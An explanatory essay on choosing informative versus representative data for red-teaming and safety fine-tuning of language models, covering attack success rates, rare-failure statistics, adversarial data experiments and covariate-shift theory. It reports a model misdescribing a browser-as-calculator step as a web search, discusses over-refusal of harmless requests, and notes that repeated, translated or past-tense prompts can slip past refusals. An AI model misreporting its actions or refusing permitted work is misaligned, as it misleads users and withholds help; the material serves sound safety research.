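# Representative versus informative data for red-teaming and safety fine-tuning

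## What is the choice between informative and representative safety data?

Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses before someone else does. With large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, people or other programs usually do this by writing prompts meant to make the model misbehave. Red-team data consists of these prompts, the model's responses and labels that mark each response as acceptable or not. Safety fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of how to respond to harmful, borderline and harmless requests. Both need labelled examples, and labels are expensive, so developers have to choose which examples to label. They can pick informative examples, whose labels should change the model, or reduce uncertainty about it, more than the label of a random example would. Or they can collect a representative sample, which has the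 same mix of inputs that users send.

### Where the prompts come from

In a harmless example of red-teaming, an operator might tell a cooking assistant to keep one ingredient secret, and a tester might then ask it for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of that ingredient. Real campaigns look for more serious failures. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that people write by hand, attacks that models generate in bulk, and mixtures of the two. It also reports that testers found GPT-4o, a model that can hold spoken conversations, would sometimes imitate the user's voice unprompted.

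Safety fine-tuning pairs a prompt with the response the developer wants. In one example from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), a user likes talking to AIs more than to real people, and OpenAI teaches the model to give a friendly reply that points the user back towards other people. This training should also include harmless requests such as "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine programming question with a violent verb. Developers call it over-refusal when a model refuses a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one.

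Deployment traffic is whatever users send to the released model, and a typical item is a request to cut a cover letter down to one page. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They sampled uniformly, so every eligible user message had the same chance of selection. They excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with file attachments and users who had not agreed to let OpenAI use their data for model improvement, so the sample is representative only of the remaining traffic.

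### Two distributions and one average

The target distribution $p$ is the distribution of inputs on which performance matters, which in safety work is usually deployment traffic. The selection distribution $q$ is the one the labelled examples came from. Red-teamers seldom write $q$ down. It results from their hunches, expertise and languages, and *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that most testing is still in English.

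Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, define the risk of a model as its expected loss over the target distribution. For a model $m$ with parameters $\theta$, inputs $x$ and correct responses $y$,

$$R(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}\big[L(m(x,\theta),\,y)\big].$$

The loss $L$ measures the difference between the model's output and the correct response, averaged over inputs drawn from $p$, the distribution of inputs that users produce. Training on selected data minimises the same average with inputs drawn from $q$ instead.

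Covariate shift means that $p$ and $q$ differ but the correct response to any given input stays the same. The Python question should get the same answer in a red-team set as in ordinary traffic, even though it is far more common in the red-team set. If the red-team labelers apply a stricter policy than the one in force after release, the correct responses change too, and the problem is no longer covariate shift.

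How much the shift matters depends on whether the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation between inputs and outputs. Sloman and colleagues illustrate this with data that follow the curve $x^2$ and a model that can only fit straight lines through the origin. The best slope is 0.75 when the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, but 0.375 when they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. A model that could represent the curve would recover it from either set, given enough points.

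### Measuring the two qualities

The simplest measure of informativeness is the model's uncertainty. Suppose a classifier labels messages as risky or safe. If it gives a message a 50% chance of being risky, the entropy is 1 bit. If it gives a message a 0.1% chance, the entropy is about 0.011 bits. Labeling the first message should therefore resolve roughly 90 times as much uncertainty as labeling the second. This is the reasoning behind active learning, which uses the current model to choose the next examples to label.

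Raw uncertainty has an obvious flaw, which is that some questions stay uncertain however many labels anyone buys. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's responses to sensitive conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Expected information gain allows for this by subtracting the disagreement that would remain even if the parameters were known:

$$\mathrm{EIG}(x)=H[y\mid x]-\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\,H[y\mid x,\theta],$$

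where $H$ is entropy and the average runs over the parameter values that are still plausible. What is left is the amount that the label should reduce uncertainty about the parameters.

Red-teamers mostly use a cruder number, the attack success rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the fraction of attacks that a judge, human or automatic, counts as having elicited the undesirable behaviour. The paper points out that the rate depends on the choice of harmful requests, the judge, and how the tester combines repeated tries. The last of these can have by far the largest effect. An attack that works 5% of the time on a single try has about a 92% chance of working at least once in 50 independent tries. A high success rate shows that a prompt is worth labelling and training on, but it describes the attacks, and ordinary users may never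 send anything like them.

The basic measure of representativeness is the density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$ of the target to the sample, which equals 1 everywhere when the two match. The same ratio can serve as an importance weight on each example's loss. If 1 in 1,000 traffic messages is risky but half the messages in a red-team set are, the ratio is 0.002 for risky messages and about 2 for the rest, assuming the two sources otherwise match.

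Nobody can write down the density of human conversation, so analysts often compare samples directly. Maximum mean discrepancy does this with a similarity score $k$ between pairs of prompts:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(z,z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,z),$$

with $x,x'$ drawn from $p$ and $z,z'$ from $q$. It adds the average similarity within each sample and subtracts twice the average similarity across them. With a suitable $k$ the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. It is a poor alarm for rare dangers, though. Delete every risky message from the traffic above, and the discrepancy between what remains and the full traffic is only a thousandth of the discrepancy between risky and ordinary messages. A sample with no risky messages at all would look almost perfectly representative.

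### Why random sampling is costly

If one message in 1,000 carries some risk, 5,000 random messages contain about five such cases, and collecting 500 would require labeling about half a million messages. Some risks are even rarer. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contained indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, 0.03% indicated heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.01% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At those rates, 5,000 random messages would contain two or three cases of the first kind, one or two of the second, and most likely none of the third.

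Those are risky inputs, and the model will handle most of them properly. Suppose it fails on one risky message in ten. The overall failure rate is then one in 10,000, so a sample of 5,000 messages contains 0.5 failures on average, and about 61% of such samples contain none.

A clean sample, meaning one with no failures, still puts an upper limit on the plausible failure rate. If the true failure rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent samples is $(1-r)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving gives $r\approx 3/n$, which is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Medical researchers call this the rule of three, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for trials of more than 30 people in which nobody had the side effect. For a language model, 5,000 clean responses rule out failure rates above roughly one in 1,700. To rule out rates above one in 100,000,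 a developer needs 300,000 clean responses.

Measuring a failure rate takes more responses than bounding it. The relative error of a count is about one over the square root of the number of failures seen, so an estimate good to 10% needs about 100 failures. At one failure in 10,000, that means a million labelled responses. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, faced this problem with Qwen3-8B, a small model they had fine-tuned to write code that securely compares two secret tokens. Two thousand attempts typically produced no insecure code from either the fine-tuned model or the original. Showing that fine-tuning had lowered the failure rate at all took a few hundred thousand attempts. They repeated a single prompt, whereas a survey of traffic would draw many, but the arithmetic is the same. The better safety fine-tuning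 works, the more responses it takes to measure the remaining failure rate.

Small tests can also miss rare failures that happen every day in deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) observe in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluation sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. A failure that occurs once in a million responses has a 0.5% chance of appearing in a test of 5,000, but it happens about a thousand times a day in a model that gives a billion daily responses.

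An automatic screen can reduce the number of messages a reviewer has to read. If one message in 1,000 is risky, and the screen catches 99% of risky messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others, about 9% of the flagged messages are risky. A reviewer then reads about 11 messages for each risky one found, compared with 1,000 under random sampling. But the flagged messages are no longer a random sample, and the reviewer sees only the kinds of risk that the screen can recognise.

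### Three uses that need different samples

Developers use safety data to find a model's failures, to remove them through training and to estimate how often they occur. Much of the confusion about whether informative or representative data is better comes from treating these three uses as one.

A tester looking for a failure needs to find only one instance, however improbable the prompt, and so should look wherever failures seem likely. OpenAI acknowledges in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that its method of replaying real conversations with a new model cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million of them, which is why OpenAI keeps red-teaming.

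Reviewing random traffic uncovers some problems that attackers miss, since attackers look where they expect trouble. Williams and colleagues report that an audit of replayed conversations would have caught "calculator hacking" before the release of GPT-5.1. The model was using a browser tool as a calculator and presenting this to the user as a web search. Failures like this occur in ordinary use, so reviewers can find them without provoking them if they read enough traffic.

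Training a model out of a failure takes many examples of that failure and close variants of it. Otherwise, the model may learn to avoid only one wording. Random data contains too few examples. If five of 5,000 messages are risky, a model that gets only those five wrong has an error rate of 0.1%, which leaves training almost nothing to correct. But a training set made up only of attacks gives the model no practice in telling the Python question from a threat, so the set also needs harmless requests.

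Selected data is most misleading when someone takes it at face value to estimate prevalence, the share of deployed responses that show a given misbehaviour. OpenAI tested an earlier version of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 challenging mental-health conversations, chosen because they were likely to elicit bad responses, and graded it as behaving as desired only 27% of the time. OpenAI warned that the error rates did not represent average traffic. Only about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, so even a model that mishandled every one of them would fail on about one message in 10,000.

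OpenAI now publishes both kinds of number together. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), one set of scores comes from cases that earlier models had handled badly. These scores are useful for comparing models, but they don't measure how often to expect a problem. A separate forecast estimates that from uniformly sampled conversations, and puts violations of the harassment policy at about 8.6 per 100,000 conversation turns.

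### The case for each side

The argument for informative data starts with attackers, who do not choose prompts at random. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, says that safety arguments based on average-case behaviour give little assurance if an attacker can force the model into rare but unsafe states. A prompt that the model refuses 99% of the time will usually look safe in a single test, but someone who sends it 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Jones and colleagues found many queries with a small but non-zero chance of eliciting harmful output. For the gravest harms, such as help with a chemical weapon, one success may be enough, and in that case the average failure rate across traffic is the wrong quantity to minimise.

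On the other hand, very few users are attackers, and training aimed at them can make the model less useful to everyone else. Suppose safety fine-tuning leads a model to refuse 1% of harmless requests. In 100,000 messages, with the one-in-1,000 rate of risky requests used above, it would refuse about 1,000 harmless requests while protecting against at most 100 risky ones. UK AISI acknowledges that adversarial training, meaning training on inputs chosen to make the model fail, can generalise poorly and harm benign capability, but considers it important for removing worst-case behaviour. Williams and colleagues also criticise the usual test prompts as a "deliberately distorted slice" of possible inputs.

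The conflict is probably less stark in practice than in the arithmetic. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the new model handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and also refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI had also changed the pre-training data and the grading used in later training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the attack data.

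## Does training on adversarial examples help on ordinary inputs?

To isolate the effect of attack data, researchers can give two groups of people the same writing task, ask only one group to attack a model, and train identical models on what each group writes. Three experiments did this in 2021, using reading comprehension rather than safety. They used models such as BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, which had a few hundred million parameters and were fine-tuned for one task at a time. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiments with current models, so they are still the most direct evidence on this question.

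### Asking for attacks and keeping only the hits

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 741 crowdworkers to three groups. One group wrote questions to fool BERT, another wrote questions to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without seeing a model. All the workers read short Wikipedia passages, wrote five questions about each and marked the answers in the text. Everyone got the same base pay, but workers trying to fool a model earned a bonus for each question it got wrong, which could double their pay.

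The researchers then built three matched datasets for each model. For example, if three of the five questions attackers wrote about a passage fooled BERT, the first dataset included those three. The second included three chosen at random from all five, whether or not they had fooled BERT. The third included three standard questions about the same passage, written by people who saw no model. Each BERT dataset had about 11,300 training questions.

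The table shows how RoBERTa did after training on each BERT dataset. The scores are exact match, the percentage of answers identical to the reference answer. The last column is the average score on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources.

| Training questions | Test: fooling questions | Test: random attempts | Test: standard questions | Original development set | Twelve other datasets |
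|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling questions | 49.2 | 64.9 | 67.9 | 41.4 | 38.0 |
| Random attempts by attackers | 48.0 | 70.3 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 42.6 |
| Standard questions | 42.9 | 67.0 | 74.4 | 51.0 | 43.9 |

Training on questions written to fool a model worked best on other such questions and badly almost everywhere else. Of the test sets, the original development set is closest to ordinary traffic because it comes from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches. On that set, RoBERTa scored 9.6 points lower after training on these questions than after training on standard ones.

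The middle row shows that most of the loss on the development set came from throwing away the failed attacks. Asking people to attack brought 5.1 of the 6.3 points gained on the fooling test and lowered the development score by only 0.4 points. Throwing away the failed attacks added another 1.2 points on the fooling test and lowered the development score by another 9.2. When the researchers trained BERT and ELECTRA on the same data, random attempts led to higher scores than fooling questions even on the fooling test, although those scores varied by several points between runs.

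On all 12 other datasets, which range from biomedical questions to trivia, RoBERTa did better when trained on random attempts than on fooling questions. BERT did significantly better when trained on standard questions than on adversarial ones on nine of the 12, by more than 10 points on six. The clearest exception was DROP, another adversarially built dataset, which tests numerical reasoning. RoBERTa scored 24.4 there when trained on standard questions, 34.1 with fooling questions and 38.1 with random attempts.

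Mixing in ordinary data only partly offset the harm. When Kaushik and colleagues added each dataset to 23,100 of the original training questions, RoBERTa scored between 72.6 and 73.0 on the development set in every case. Across the 12 other datasets, however, adding the fooling questions lowered the average from 46.6 to 42.2, while adding random attempts raised it to 47.0 and adding standard questions raised it to 47.7.

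One reason is that the fooling questions were a skewed sample. BERT was probably good at dates, so attackers learned to avoid asking about them, and the filter removed many of the date questions they wrote. Of 1,130 validation questions of each kind, 148 standard questions, 103 random attempts and 50 fooling questions began with "when".

Mistakes by the question writers may be another reason. If a worker marks the wrong answer, a model that answers correctly appears to have been fooled. If 4% of questions have a wrong reference answer and the model gets 60% of the others right, about 9% of the questions that appear to fool it are mistakes. If the model gets 95% right, the share rises to about 45%. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) proves more generally that repeated adversarial collection with noisy labels concentrates on mislabelled examples. Keeping only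 the questions that fool the model is selecting on the outcome, which also causes many statistical problems unrelated to labelling errors.

### Twenty rounds against an improving model

Kaushik and colleagues collected one round of attacks against models that never changed. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) suspected that one round was too short a test, and ran 20 in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*. Their task was natural language inference, deciding whether a statement follows from a passage.

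The researchers compared three ways of collecting statements. One group of workers wrote statements without seeing a model. Another tried to fool a static model, which stayed the same throughout. The third tried to fool a dynamic model, which the researchers retrained after every round on everything that group had written. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and other workers checked every label. About 7,000 statements per group passed the checks, including many that had not fooled the model.

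For the test, three of the researchers and five outside specialists wrote 1,000 statements without a model to fool. They tried to make the statements challenging and to cover a wide range of reasoning. Standard data gave the best accuracy for the first four rounds, but its gains slowed and it soon lost its lead. By round 20, the model trained on dynamic adversarial data was 84.4% accurate and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on standard data, which implies about 79% accuracy for standard data. Humans scored 93.2%.

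Dynamic adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as standard ones, but Wallace and colleagues considered them better value. Spending the difference on more standard examples would probably not have helped much once the gains from adding them had levelled off.

The result is narrow because all the statements concerned the same ten passages. By the end, the model had trained on roughly 700 examples about each passage in the test. On two other tests with different passages, none of the three datasets made much difference compared with the starting model. The specialists' statements also were not a sample of what ordinary users write. The experiment shows that adversarial data can help with difficult new examples that nobody designed to fool a model, at least on familiar material.

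### Why the results differ

Wallace and colleagues favoured the number of rounds as the explanation, and their curves support it. If they had stopped after four rounds, they would have concluded that standard data was better, much as Kaushik and colleagues did after one.

But a third experiment, *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), found a benefit after a single round. It randomly assigned workers to write questions either normally or to fool a fixed version of ELECTRA, and collected 2,000 validated examples of each kind. Answers were scored by word overlap with the reference, which gives partial credit. On the same family of 12 datasets that Kaushik and colleagues used, models trained on the adversarial data scored 58.8, compared with 52.0 for those trained on the normal data. On SQuAD, a standard reading test, they scored slightly lower, at 85.0 compared with 85.7.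 Fewer than one in 50 of the attackers' questions fooled ELECTRA, so almost all the benefit must have come from failed attacks.

In theory, more rounds may stop helping. Shirali and colleagues analyse a process in which each round trains a classifier, finds its errors and adds them to the next training set. If each classifier has an error rate of $\epsilon$ on its own training distribution, a majority vote of the first three can reduce the error on the target distribution to the order of $\epsilon^2$. For $\epsilon = 5\%$, that is about 0.25%, up to a constant factor. The guarantee assumes clean labels and a starting distribution close to the target. After the third round, progress can stall because new classifiers may fail on cases that earlier ones got right. This is a worst case, and accuracy in the 20-round experiment kept rising well after round three.

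Updating the model helped, but static adversarial data, collected without updating, also significantly beat standard data after 20 rounds. The researchers repeated the comparison with ALBERT, a different model from the one the workers had attacked. It reached 83.1% with standard data, 84.6% with static adversarial data and 85.8% with dynamic data, so roughly half of the gain came without any updating.

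Updating the model probably helped partly by improving coverage, meaning how much of the range of possible inputs the examples represent. Workers can keep repeating a trick that fools a fixed model, but they have to look for new ones once the model is retrained. The dynamic dataset contained about 25,600 distinct word pairs, compared with 23,300 in a standard dataset of the same size, and its examples were less similar to one another. Variety cannot be the whole explanation, because the static examples were slightly more similar to one another than the standard ones, and training on them still produced a better model.

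The number of passages also differed greatly. Kaushik and colleagues' BERT datasets had about three training questions for each of 3,400 passages. When each passage has hundreds of examples, standard writers may run out of obvious things to say, which would give attackers an advantage. This is a guess, because nobody has varied only the number of passages.

The treatment of failed attacks and labelling errors seems at least as important. The two experiments that favoured adversarial data kept the failed attacks and had other workers check every example. Kaushik and colleagues got their worst results from successful attacks alone, and had workers check only about a fifth of the questions. This doesn't explain why their random attempts did slightly worse than standard questions on the 12 other datasets, when adversarial data did much better than standard data in the third experiment. Bartolo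 and colleagues point out that the benefit of adversarial data tends to be larger in small datasets, and *Dynabench* (2021) cites earlier evidence of the same pattern. But in the 20-round experiment, standard data did best when the datasets were smallest.

### How far the results carry over to current models

Recent experiments mostly use difficult examples from an existing pool rather than attacks written by people, but they still test whether a model learns more from examples that are hard for it.

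Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on subsets of three question-answering datasets. They ranked the examples by five measures of difficulty, such as how low a probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Random subsets did about as well as the hardest ones, and often better. To find out why, the researchers grouped similar examples into clusters and measured how much each subset's mix of clusters differed from the full dataset's. Accuracy fell as this difference grew, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. That matches the skew in the fooling questions, although a correlation cannot prove that poor coverage caused the lower accuracy.

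Another method is to draw one example from each cluster. OLMo was trained on different subsets of a 50,000-example sample from Tülu 3, a broad mixture of instructions and answers, each a quarter of the sample. On writing code, it scored 40.2% with the clustered subset, 37.5% with a random one, and at most 32.3% with any of the difficulty-based subsets tested. In the question-answering experiments, choosing the hardest example within each cluster did not improve results further.

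Other results favour hard examples. In *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models on reasoning problems. Training on the hardest tenth of the problems gave gains of up to 47%, compared with 3–15% for easy ones. Their method compares several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce a given answer, does not have this limitation, but *The Harder The Better* (2025) reports that hard examples work better than a random sample of the same size there too.

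The measured benefit of hard examples also depends on what they are compared with. In *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), a translation model used the right technical terms 89.9% of the time after training only on hard sentences, and 78.7% after training only on easy ones. A random sample came within 1.3 points of the hard set because the source texts were full of hard sentences. A mixture with one-quarter hard sentences produced 71% of the full gain. In safety data, by contrast, a random sample of traffic contains hardly any attacks.

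Keeping only a model's failures can also work with careful handling. Kazoom, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Fail On*, generated inference examples automatically and kept those that a small RoBERTa model got wrong. They discarded any example if one or more of three judge models disagreed with its label, and mixed the rest with original data. A selection program chose which kinds of failure to train on and lost points if the model got worse at ordinary examples. Accuracy on SNLI, a standard non-adversarial test, rose from 88.5% to 92.6%. These safeguards address the skew and labelling errors that probably hurt the earlier fooling dataset, although the model tested was still from the older generation.

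Updating the opponent has also helped in safety training. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of the chat model Qwen2.5-14B on fixed attack data. They trained another copy as both attacker and defender, so the attacks changed as the defence improved. They also trained both copies on ordinary instructions. On one set of adversarial prompts, the rate of harmful responses fell from 16.9% to 12.2% with fixed attacks and to 8.0% with changing ones. On another set, the two methods performed equally well. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern on a larger scale at OpenAI, where models trained against an attacker that kept learning became more robust than models trained against frozen attackers.

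The effect on ordinary requests is harder to interpret than the effect on attacks. When Liu and colleagues left ordinary instructions out of training, the model's win rate against GPT-4o on everyday requests fell from 36.9% to 22.5% with fixed attacks and 21.0% with changing ones. The reasoning format probably had a lot to do with the fall, since another version trained without ordinary instructions and without a private reasoning step scored 37.7%. The fall may therefore have a different cause from the similar-looking loss on Google searches in 2021. Over-refusal rose little, if at all, in these versions, perhaps because half of the starting prompts were harmless.

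Fixed attack sets still have a coverage problem. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (2026) argues that small sets poorly represent the range of harmful requests, so a model that has learned to refuse a request may comply when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense.

Some methods still discard failed attacks. *ReSI* (2026), a system for repeated safety training, attacks the current model in each round and keeps only the attempts that draw an unsafe response. The same filter produced the fooling dataset in 2021. It is easier to justify in safety work, where the model already handles the failed attacks properly and may have little to learn from them. But including failed attacks could still preserve variety in the training data and help the model keep its existing good behaviour. Developers could easily test this by training a second copy on an equal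 number of randomly chosen attempts and comparing the two on ordinary requests.

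## Why can well-chosen informative examples produce a worse model?

Skewed coverage and wrong labels probably explain much of the harm that the fooling questions did in 2021. But informative examples can also produce a worse model when the model is misspecified, even if every label is sound and the developer can collect as many examples as they like. A misspecified model has to be wrong on some inputs, and the choice of training examples determines which ones. A model with two parameters is enough to show the effect.

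### A straight line through a curve

Suppose the correct response to an input $x$ between 0 and 1 is $x^2$, and users send every input equally often. Each label is the correct response plus random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The developer fits a straight line by least squares, which minimises the average squared gap between the line and the labels.

If the truth really were a line, the best place to buy labels would be the two ends, because distant points fix a slope more firmly than close ones. With $n$ labels, the variance of the estimated slope is

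$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat b)=\frac{\sigma^2}{nV},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the chosen inputs. Putting half the labels at each end makes $V$ equal to 1/4, the largest possible value, while spreading them evenly gives 1/12. The variance of the slope is therefore three times smaller with the labels at the ends. In linear regression, as Sloman and colleagues note, choosing each input by expected information gain eventually produces a classical design called D-optimal. For a line, that means half the labels at each end.

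But the truth is a curve. Labels at 0 average 0 and labels at 1 average 1, so the fitted line approaches $y=x$. Its mean squared error in use is

$$\int_0^1 (x-x^2)^2\,dx=\tfrac13-\tfrac12+\tfrac15=\tfrac1{30}.$$

Evenly spread labels lead to $y=x-\tfrac16$ instead, with an error of

$$\int_0^1 \left(x-\tfrac16-x^2\right)^2dx=\tfrac1{180},$$

which is six times smaller. The line through the ends is too high everywhere in between. At the midpoint it predicts 0.5, and the correct response is 0.25.

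More labels at the ends do not help, and neither does weighting one end more than the other, since $y=x$ already fits both. The training data show only noise around this line, so the developer has no sign that a straight line is the wrong shape. A few labels near the middle would reveal the curve, but a selection rule that assumes a straight line ranks those inputs last.

Examples at the ends still have an advantage when labels are scarce and noisy. The table separates the error caused by noise, which shrinks as the developer buys more labels, from the error caused by the model's wrong shape, which does not.

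| Where the labels go | Line after unlimited labels | Error from the wrong shape | Added error from noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at each end | $y=x$ | 1/30 | $1.33\,\sigma^2/n$ |
| Half at the ends, half evenly spread | $y=x-1/12$ | 1/80 | $1.5\,\sigma^2/n$ |
| Evenly spread | $y=x-1/6$ | 1/180 | $2\,\sigma^2/n$ |

Adding the last two columns shows that the ends beat the even spread when $n$ is below $24\sigma^2$, which is about 24 labels if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Above that, the even spread is better, and adding more labels never eliminates the difference. This may be one reason adversarial data often helps most in small datasets.

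Compared with using only the ends, the mixed design removes three-quarters of the avoidable error caused by fitting the wrong shape. It also keeps three-quarters of the noise reduction that using only the ends gives over an even spread.

A quadratic model, $y=a+bx+cx^2$, doesn't have this problem. It has three coefficients, and the average labels at any three distinct inputs determine them. At 0, 1/2 and 1, the labels average 0, 1/4 and 1, and the only quadratic through those points is $x^2$. Three inputs between 0 and 0.1 would lead to the same curve, though the noise would take far longer to average out, so the choice of inputs affects only how fast the model learns.

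Two points would not be enough to identify the quadratic. Every curve of the form $x^2+c\,x(1-x)$, including the straight line $y=x$, passes through both ends, so labels collected there cannot distinguish these curves, however many there are.

### What training converges to

The same thing happens in any model trained by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that give the observed labels the highest probability. Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out where such training ends up when the selected inputs differ from those in use. Let $D(x,\theta)$ be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution of responses to $x$ and the model's. It measures how far apart the two are, and it is zero only when they match. With unlimited labels and no weighting, training finds

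$$\theta_q=\arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\,D(x,\theta),$$

the model closest to the truth on the selected inputs. The developer wants the model closest to the truth on the target distribution $p$. For a line with normally distributed noise of fixed size, $D$ is proportional to the squared error, so the formula gives the lines in the table.

Tian (2024) gives a short proof in *Lecture 3* that the two goals coincide in a well-specified model. Some setting $\theta^*$ reproduces the truth, so $D(x,\theta^*)$ is zero at every input. Since $D$ is never negative, no other setting can have a lower average over any set of inputs. In a misspecified model, no setting makes $D$ zero everywhere. Lowering $D$ on some inputs then raises it on others, and $q$ determines how much each input counts.

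Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, proved a stronger result for the well-specified case. Under some regularity conditions, no method can beat plain maximum likelihood on the selected data by more than a constant factor. Once $n$ is large enough, the excess error in use is, up to a logarithmic factor, of the order of

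$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(I_p\,I_q^{-1}\right)}{n}.$$

$I_q$ is the Fisher information of the selected data, which measures how precisely the labels determine each parameter. $I_p$ is the Fisher information of the target distribution, which measures how much an error in each parameter matters in use. For a straight line, the trace is 4/3 with labels at the ends and 2 with labels evenly spread (last column of the table). If the true relationship were a straight line, the informative design would therefore need a third fewer labels for the same accuracy.

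The trace also shows that a large shift can have a small effect on a well-specified model. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, the training inputs follow a $d$-dimensional standard normal distribution. If the target distribution has the same spread but its centre is a distance $r$ away, the trace is $d+r^2$. With 100 dimensions, moving the centre by 10 standard deviations only doubles the number of labels needed. Ge and colleagues also show that when the model is misspecified, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer.

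A more flexible model can still have this problem. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues, 2023) extends Shimodaira's result to kernel ridge regression, a family of methods that ranges from straight lines to very flexible curves. If the model can't represent the true function, the fitted curve still converges to the best approximation on the training inputs. But a more flexible model can usually approximate the true function more closely, which makes the choice of inputs matter less.

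### How much worse it can get

The straight line was six times worse than it had to be. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) shows how bad the error can get in general. Suppose some available model is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on every input, and let $C$ be the largest value of the density ratio $p(x)/q(x)$. Then, with unlimited data, the model chosen by least squares can have a squared error in use arbitrarily close to $C\varepsilon^2$, even though an available model has an error of at most $\varepsilon^2$.

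The proof uses a choice between two models, which can be restated in terms of safety data. Suppose 99% of the training examples are attacks and 1% are ordinary requests, but users send only ordinary requests. The density ratio on ordinary requests is then 100. Suppose also the correct score for every message is 0.5. An even model scores everything 0.55. A lopsided model scores every attack 0.5, which is correct, and every ordinary request 0.99.

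On the training data, the even model has a mean squared error of 0.0025. The lopsided model has a mean squared error of about 0.24 on 1% of the data and zero on the rest, for an average of 0.0024. Least squares therefore selects the lopsided model, and would still select it given more data from the same mixture, even though its error in use is 96 times that of the even model.

The density ratio also makes finite data less useful. Amortila and colleagues' bound has a second term, proportional to $C/n$, so with a ratio of 100, 10,000 labels can be only as useful as about 100. That part of the loss shrinks toward zero as the dataset grows.

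The method they propose, disagreement-based regression, prevents a model from making up for large errors in one place with many tiny gains elsewhere. It compares every pair of candidate models, counting only the training inputs on which their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$, and picks the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad:

$$\hat f=\arg\min_{f}\max_{g}\ \frac1n\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau}\Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

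Setting $\tau=3\varepsilon$ gives 0.15 in the example. The even and lopsided models differ by 0.05 on attacks, so the method excludes attacks from the comparison. They differ by 0.44 on ordinary requests, where the even model is far more accurate, so the method picks the even model. It needs no information about which inputs users will send.

With unlimited data, the method's error in use is at most $17\varepsilon^2$ for any finite density ratio, which improves on the worst case for least squares only when the ratio is above 17. The guarantee also needs a model that is nearly right on every input. If the best available model is only accurate on average over the training data, no method that has to choose one of the available models can avoid multiplying the error by the density ratio. Amortila and colleagues add that the method does not appear computationally tractable, so nobody could use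 it as it stands to train a language model. The result still shows that the damage comes partly from the training method, not from the data alone.

*Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) describes an active learning algorithm whose guarantee holds as long as the misspecification is no larger than the error the developer will accept. Roughly, a developer who accepts 5% error can use a model with an unavoidable error of 5%, but selecting examples becomes risky when the developer wants a lower error than the model can reach.

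### Splitting the error into three parts

A density ratio describes how unrepresentative the data are, but two datasets with the same ratio can do different amounts of harm. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2026), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, account for some of the difference by splitting the error in use. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best available model for the target distribution and $\hat f$ the model that training produced. Expanding the square gives

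$$\mathbb{E}_p(\hat f-f^*)^2=\mathbb{E}_p(\bar f-f^*)^2+\mathbb{E}_p(\hat f-\bar f)^2+2A_p,$$
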